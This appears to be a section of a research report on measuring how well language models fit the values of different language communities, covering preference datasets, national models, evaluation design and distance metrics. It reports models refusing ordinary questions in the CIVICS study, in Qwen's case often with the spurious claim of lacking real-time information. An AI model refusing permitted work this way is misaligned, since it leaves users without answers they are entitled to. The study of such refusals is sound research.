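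Ratings may reveal little about values. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) had 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries rate models' answers. Yao and colleagues examined its conversations about values and controversial subjects and found that only 11.4% of the participants' explanations mentioned agreement with an answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. A model tuned on such ratings would mostly learn to be helpful and accurate. Yao and colleagues instead had people select and rank the values that mattered in a situation before writing their own answer. A language model judged that 95.3% of the answers fitted the stated values, compared with 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values, so the ranking carried information that a simple choice between answers would have lost.

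### A preference dataset from five countries

Another weakness of translated English preferences is that raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, but their ratings cannot show this if every reply is secular.

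Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests in their own language and chose among four replies, three of which were selected to express different values. In every country, preferences varied widely on the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their scores were secular and self-expressive, and their replies covered only 41% of the human preferences. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-related values.

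When the researchers drew four separate replies from a model, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Asking for four replies that "represent diverse values" in a single request raised this to 60%.

They then used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. At least ten people rated the same replies for 2,582 of the prompts, so developers can see where people disagree.

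The dataset has not been shown to improve community fit. Zhang and colleagues showed that varied replies make values easier to teach. Llama models tuned on ordinary replies beat the originals at expressing a chosen value only about as often as chance, while those tuned on varied replies won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. But the prompts came from PRISM and were nearly all in English, and GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results. The experiment did not test whether a model tuned on Indian participants' choices gives answers that Hindi speakers prefer.

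Most languages have far less preference data than English. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) trained models on preferences in several languages so that they could adapt quickly to a new one. With only 100 comparisons in the new language, the method improved win rates by up to 33.4% over standard training. But the tests measured how well the models followed instructions, and a model that starts from other languages' preferences may keep some of the values those preferences reflect.

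### National models and their home communities

Governments and companies in many countries have built "sovereign" models, which they present as national alternatives to mainly English ones. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models suit the people they are for. They used multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams, then had native speakers rate from 1 to 5 how well the models' answers to open questions fitted local norms.

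| Language | Local or regional model | Correct answers: that model / GPT-4o | Fit with local norms: that model / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85% / 82% | 3.8 / 4.2 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95% / 98% | 4.8 / 4.9 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72% / 88% | 4.3 / 4.8 |
| Thai | Typhoon | 46% / 73% | 3.0 / 4.0 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 | 61% / 95% | 1.8 / 5.0 |

GPT-4o received the higher rating for fit in every language. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 are much smaller, so it is more informative to compare them with Llama 3 8B, the American model their developers built on. Typhoon scored higher than Llama 3 for fluency in Thai (3.0 to 1.0) but lower for fit with local norms (3.0 to 3.5). Nordic-Llama3 scored lower than Llama 3 on both. So the Thai developers improved the model's language without improving its fit, at least on this small test. The study had only 15 raters for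 all six languages, and Nordic-Llama3 came from Sweden, so it was not quite a local model for Norway. HyperClovaX did score higher than GPT-4o for cultural fit (4.7 to 4.3) when the models continued a Korean novel.

The two adapted models were also less safe. Prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards succeeded 15.6% of the time with Llama 3 and about two to three times as often with Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3. Local adaptation can therefore weaken the commitments that a fixed core should protect. Local development doesn't guarantee reliability either. *Buy versus Build an LLM* mentions a legal chatbot that New York City built for more than $600,000 and shut down because its advice was unreliable.

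*The Masked Advantage* (2026) gives some evidence in favour of local models. Most models answered questions about Arab culture slightly better when asked in English, but models from the United Arab Emirates did clearly better in Arabic. Chinese models had a similar advantage in Chinese. The paper compares each model with itself in another language, so it does not show that the local models knew more than foreign ones. Like much of Chae and colleagues' test, it also tests cultural knowledge more than positions on contested questions.

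The evidence is mixed on whether models reflect the values of the countries that developed them. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that American and Chinese models do, and that their values mostly do not change with the prompt language. But *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found that none of eight models, two of them Chinese, aligned strongly with China. Both findings can be true if Chinese models are closer to Chinese values than American models are, but still not close. Yao and colleagues tested regional models and models that developers had tuned for a particular culture. Telling these models to answer as members of the culture brought their answers closer to the community's, but small random samples of real members still represented the community better.

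### Authority over the data

National models also leave open who decides on a community's behalf. Apertus's developers consulted Swiss residents, but not speakers of most of the languages it answers in. Where a state censors the press, a state-funded model would give the censor control over the training data as well.

A language community would have authority over its data only if a body its members trust could decide what developers collect, who may train on it and for what purposes. Current projects give communities less control. Participants in Yao and colleagues' study could reject any question they found unimportant, implausible or not distinctive of their culture, but the researchers had already filtered the list with GPT-5.2. For Community Alignment, Meta paid raters $28 to $90 an hour and had outside advisers review its plans, then released the data publicly. Public release helps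 small developers, including those in the raters' countries, but makes it hard for a community to refuse a particular use later. Deleting a record from a dataset also does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

Control over ratings matters most for the people their own community is least likely to protect. Ratings from gay Arabic speakers could help a model answer them well, but could also endanger the raters if a hostile government identified them. A community body could also exclude their ratings. The body would therefore need rules that protect minorities from the majority it represents, including the right to contribute anonymously.

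## How to measure whether a model serves different language communities

An organization that represents a language community needs evidence before it can ask a developer for changes. If a team gathers this evidence from a model's answers in English, Arabic and Turkish, for example, it could at every step make a mistake that later looks like a finding about values.

### Choosing the people

The team has to sample communities rather than languages. Its English speakers should include Nigerians and Indians as well as Americans and Britons. Otherwise, it can't distinguish anglophone values from those of rich, secular countries. Its Arabic speakers should come from several countries, and some prompts should be in spoken varieties such as Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, because good results in Standard Arabic may not carry over to them.

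A model could fit Turkish speakers well on average but fit the poorer or more devout among them badly. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Each respondent received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a model's answers matched their own. Across the ten models, Swedes scored about 0.09 higher on average than Bulgarians, and Protestants about 0.05 higher than Muslims. Richer and more educated people also scored higher. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, roughly as much as 15 personal characteristics combined. Country and personal characteristics together explained more than either alone, so the team should record both. All the prompts were in English, so the study can't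 show whether a Bulgarian who asks in Bulgarian gets a better match.

Countries with several languages need a separate survey sample for the speakers of each language. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, put questions from Pew Research Center surveys to models in English and the local languages of 12 Asian countries and territories, including Sinhala and Tamil for Sri Lanka. But they compared the answers with national opinion, so a model's Tamil answers would score well if they resembled those of Sri Lankans in general, most of whom speak Sinhala.

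Results from smaller groups are less certain. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates this uncertainty by drawing 1,000 new samples from a group's own answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. The range containing the middle 95% of these results shows how far the figure could move by chance. This range is usually much wider for a group of 15 people than for one of 350.

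### Choosing the questions

Human-translated survey questions let researchers compare a model's answers directly with those of thousands of respondents. Labat and colleagues have released the questions they matched across eight European languages. Pew publishes its questions only in English, so Shankar and colleagues hired translators, gave some questions to more than one of them and settled differences by discussion. The translators' agreement was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The work cost $125, so expense is a weak reason to rely on machine translation. *Geometry of Values* (2026), which used Google Translate for most of its work in Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese, acknowledges that its results do not test whether a dilemma has the same moral meaning in each culture.

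Even a well-translated question reflects what its original author thought was worth asking. The team should also have members of each community write dilemmas about conflicts they know, then translate these into the other languages. The original dilemmas need not come from English. *Same Values, Different Languages?* started with dilemmas about Chinese social values and translated them into five languages, and language students checked the translations.

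Everyone writing dilemmas needs the same instructions on length and format. Li and colleagues warn that differences between their English-origin and Chinese-origin dilemmas may not be cultural, because the two sets came from different kinds of sources. If the sets are matched and a model fits Turkish speakers on translated questions but not on dilemmas they wrote themselves, the translated questions have missed something.

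### Varying the prompt

Each question needs several wordings and at least two orders of its options. Otherwise, a model's tendency to choose the first option can be mistaken for a moral preference. *GYROval* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 92% of the time. Repeating an identical prompt does not remove such a bias. *GYROval* also cites an analysis in which increasing the number of runs from one to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. The team should prioritize new wordings and orders over extra runs.

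An evaluation should treat each question, not each answer, as one observation. Forty answers to the same dilemma give much less information than one answer to each of 40 dilemmas, and counting the repeated answers as independent makes chance differences look significant.

*GYROval* tests whether models' scores and rankings are stable. It gave 20 models choices between two defensible actions, and also gave 11 of them a Russian translation. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale when the role, topic or other details changed, but the ranking of the models mostly held. A community could use such a ranking to choose between models, but not to conclude that the top model is close to its own values, because that depends on the scores themselves.

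Next, the team tests every combination of prompt language, reasoning language and cultural framing. Varying the two languages separately keeps the team from attributing the effect of one to the other. For Turkish and English, two prompt languages, two reasoning languages and three framings (none, Turkish and American) make 12 conditions. With four wordings and two orders, each question has 96 versions. The reasoning instruction should name only the language, because telling a model that it is a native speaker adds a framing. The team also needs a condition with no reasoning instruction, which is what most users experience. The main result is the fit in that condition without a framing, and the other conditions help to explain it.

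### Scoring advice

A model's questionnaire answers may not predict what it tells someone who asks for help. *GYROval* compares the values that each of 14 model configurations expressed in questionnaire answers with those it expressed in written responses to situations. The median rank correlation was 0.04, so the two were almost unrelated. An evaluation should therefore also include requests for advice in ordinary language, such as one from a woman whose widowed mother wants to move in with her but whose husband objects.

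People from the community should rate the replies in the original language, without knowing which condition produced them. They can say what each reply recommends, whether people they know would find that reasonable, and how well it reads. They should rate these separately because they may approve of a fluent reply even if they would not follow its advice. For comparison, researchers can mix in advice written by members of the community. If raters give that advice an average of 3.8 out of 5, a model that scores 3.7 is doing well.

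A language model can do some of the sorting by matching open-ended answers to survey options. Kabir and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4o's matches and agreed with 95.7% of them. This shows that GPT-4o could usually identify the position a reply took, but judging whether that position suits Turkish speakers is a different task, in which a model might apply its own norms.

### Refusals and misunderstandings

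The team should sort the outputs into usable answers, refusals, misunderstandings and unreadable text. It should calculate fit from the usable answers only and report the share of outputs in each of the other categories alongside it. Refusals should not be counted as moderate opinions, and answers to misread questions don't show the model's opinion on what was asked.

Refusals need to be counted separately from other responses. In *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) asked five models whether statements about subjects such as immigration and gay rights were true, and the models refused 351 times. They refused 77 times on English translations of German statements and 29 times on the German originals. For Italian statements, they refused 52 times on the English translations and 23 times on the originals. One model, Qwen, produced 257 of the refusals, and its most common explanation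 was that it had no access to real-time information, rather than a moral objection.

Dropping the questions that some models refuse creates another bias. In Wightman and colleagues' study, refusal rates ranged from 0.8% to 20.8%. Limiting the analysis to questions that every model answered removed eight questions, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. Communities often differ most on controversial questions.

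To check whether the model understood each dilemma, the team can add a factual question, such as who asked whom for money. The team should also keep languages in which the model does badly. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) excluded Hausa and Yoruba because open models often wrote text unrelated to the prompt. That was reasonable for a study of cultural references, but a test of how well a model serves different language communities should count such text as a failure to serve Hausa and Yoruba speakers.

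### Why averages mislead

Suppose a question uses a scale from 1 to 10, and half of a community answers 2 while the other half answers 8. The average is 5, so a model that always answers 5 matches the average exactly, although nobody in the community gave that answer.

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, exposes the mismatch. It treats the two sets of answers as heaps of earth along the scale and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other. The work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of points they move. Here half the model's answers must move from 5 to 2 and half from 5 to 8, so the distance is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3. For a scale of whole numbers from 1 to *K*, the formula is:

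*W* = sum over *j* from 1 to *K* − 1 of |*F*(*j*) − *G*(*j*)|

*F*(*j*) is the share of the community that answered *j* or lower, and *G*(*j*) is the same share for the model. In the example, *F* is 0.5 from 2 to 7, while *G* is 0 up to 4 and 1 from 5 onwards. They differ by 0.5 at six points on the scale, so the distance is again 3. Dividing by *K* − 1, the largest possible distance, gives 0.33. *ChronoCulture* (2026) uses this version to combine questions with scales of different lengths.

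Two other measures help with interpretation. Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical answer distributions to 1 for no overlap, and it ignores how far apart the answer options are. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports it alongside the Wasserstein distance. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) uses the deviation ratio, which divides the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the people's answers. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as the people's. The table applies these measures to the split community.

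| Model's answers | Average | Wasserstein distance | Total variation distance | Deviation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half 3, half 7 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Every number equally often | 5.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Half 2, half 8 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model that always answers 5 and the one that always answers 2 have the same Wasserstein distance, although only the second matches anyone in the community, and it matches half of them. The average distinguishes the two models, so both measures are worth reporting, as *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) does. The fourth row shows a more worrying problem, because a model that guesses at random comes much closer than one that always answers 5 and keeps nearly all the spread. The team therefore needs to check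 that a model's answers stay consistent under rewording and reordering before treating their variety as a reflection of the community's.

The individual scores in the study by Wightman and colleagues average the distance between a model's most common answer and each person's answer. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to answer at the midpoint of the scale. A midpoint answer is never more than half the scale away from anyone's, so a model can score well by avoiding extreme answers, even if it doesn't share the community's views. The researchers found that such habits did not explain their main results but could account for part of the pattern. A team using such scores should also calculate what a program would score by always answering at the midpoint and by guessing at random. The distance between two random halves of the community's own respondents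 shows how close a good match could reasonably be.

A model may also be able to describe how a community is split and still give everyone the same answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models may be able to describe how a group's answers are distributed but be unable to reproduce that distribution in their own answers. The team can also ask the model to estimate what share of Turkish speakers would choose each option, which helps show whether the model lacks information about the community or has the information but gives a default answer anyway.

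### What a low distance leaves out

A low average distance can hide a bad result on one topic. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, on a measure based on the Wasserstein distance. For a small Llama 3.2 model in Taiwan, the paper reports a score of 0.95 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.8, where 1 means no overlap. Both figures can't describe the same questions unless those questions have many more answer options than usual. The 0.95 probably comes from the non-religious questions and the divergence from the religious ones, where the model's answers bore little resemblance to the public's.

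The distance also does not show whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do. In Libovický's experiment, the answers closest to American averages did not, so the team should also compare the correlations between answers.

Most importantly for users, a model can reproduce a 50–50 split without being able to explain either side. The team can test this by asking the model for the best case for each position and having people who hold that position rate whether they recognize their own reasons in it. The score should be the lower of the two groups' ratings, because averaging them would let a good explanation of one side offset a caricature of the other.

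*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces X-Value, the nearest existing test. It has 4,750 questions with answers in 14 languages and separates issues with a recognized consensus from contested ones. For contested issues, annotators checked whether an answer left out important viewpoints or promoted only one. But X-Value tests whether a model can spot these faults in a text, not whether it avoids them in its own advice.

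### What existing resources cover

No published resource covers the whole protocol, but several cover parts of it. CIVICS contains 699 statements in English, French, German, Italian and Turkish, which native or near-native speakers chose from sources such as governments, news agencies and civil rights groups in nine national contexts. The statements therefore show how local institutions argue about an issue. The dataset cannot measure community fit or retained difference, because it does not record how many people agree with a statement and an Italian statement has no Turkish counterpart. Some disagreements between models were also unrelated to values. Given a statement about the legal parents of a surrogate's child, one model responded that it was true and cited the United Kingdom, while another responded that the law varies by place.

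MAKIEVAL avoids fixed answers altogether. It asks for a short text about, for example, a person from China having dinner, in 13 languages and for 19 countries and regions. A program finds the foods, books or songs in the text and matches them to entries in Wikidata, a public database that links names for the same thing across languages. It then measures how specific and varied the items are, how many belong to the country, and how far two languages produce the same ones:

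consensus = items that appear in both languages ÷ items that appear in either

If a model mentions four dishes in Chinese and four in Arabic, and two are the same, the consensus is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The larger models averaged about 0.2. The method is a useful check for stereotyped or generic writing. In one setting, a model asked in English about an American reading a favourite book chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts. But Zhao and colleagues state that their method is not designed to evaluate values, and a model can name the right dishes while giving advice that people in that community would not accept.

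| Resource | Useful for | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| CIVICS, by Pistilli and colleagues | Statements from local sources; refusals | Public opinion; matching statements across languages |
| MAKIEVAL, by Zhao and colleagues | Free text in 13 languages | Values; Hausa and Yoruba |
| European survey questions, by Labat and colleagues | Human translations; effects of order | Languages from outside Europe; advice |
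| *GYROval* | Stability of scores and rankings | Languages other than English and Russian |
| X-Value, by Chen and colleagues | Missing viewpoints in 14 languages | Fit with a community; the model's own advice |

*D2VBench* (2026) adds 10,000 everyday dilemmas and combines multiple-choice and open questions, but only in Chinese. Its developers say others could use the same procedure elsewhere. Doing so would be a good way to begin the locally written part of the test.

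### Results to fix before testing

The team should publish its criteria before it collects any answers. Otherwise, after seeing the data, it could count a small difference between languages as proof of either shared or local values. The following criteria apply to questions on which two communities' averages differ by at least two points out of ten. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment.

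| View | Retained difference on most questions | Closest public to the answers in each language | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One largely Western set of values | Between −0.3 and 0.3 | A Western public in nearly every language | Small |
| Different values in each language | 0.7 to 1.3 | That language's own speakers | Smaller than the effect of changing the language |
| Shifts that match no community | Scattered, often negative or above 1.3 | No consistent pattern | As large as the effect of language if the shifts are noise, smaller if they are systematic |

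The result must hold for the survey questions, the locally written dilemmas and the rated advice. It supports the second view only if it also appears without a cultural framing, because a good fit that requires one shows only that the model can imitate the community when told to. To support the narrower claim that the shared values are anglophone, the model's answers must also fit English-speaking publics better than comparable publics elsewhere, by more than sampling error could explain.

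The team should also decide in advance when to withhold a verdict. For example, if the model misunderstands more than a tenth of the dilemmas in Turkish, its Turkish answers should not count as evidence for any of the three views. If the retained difference is 0.5 in every language, none of the criteria are met, and the team should report a partial loss of the human difference rather than move the thresholds.
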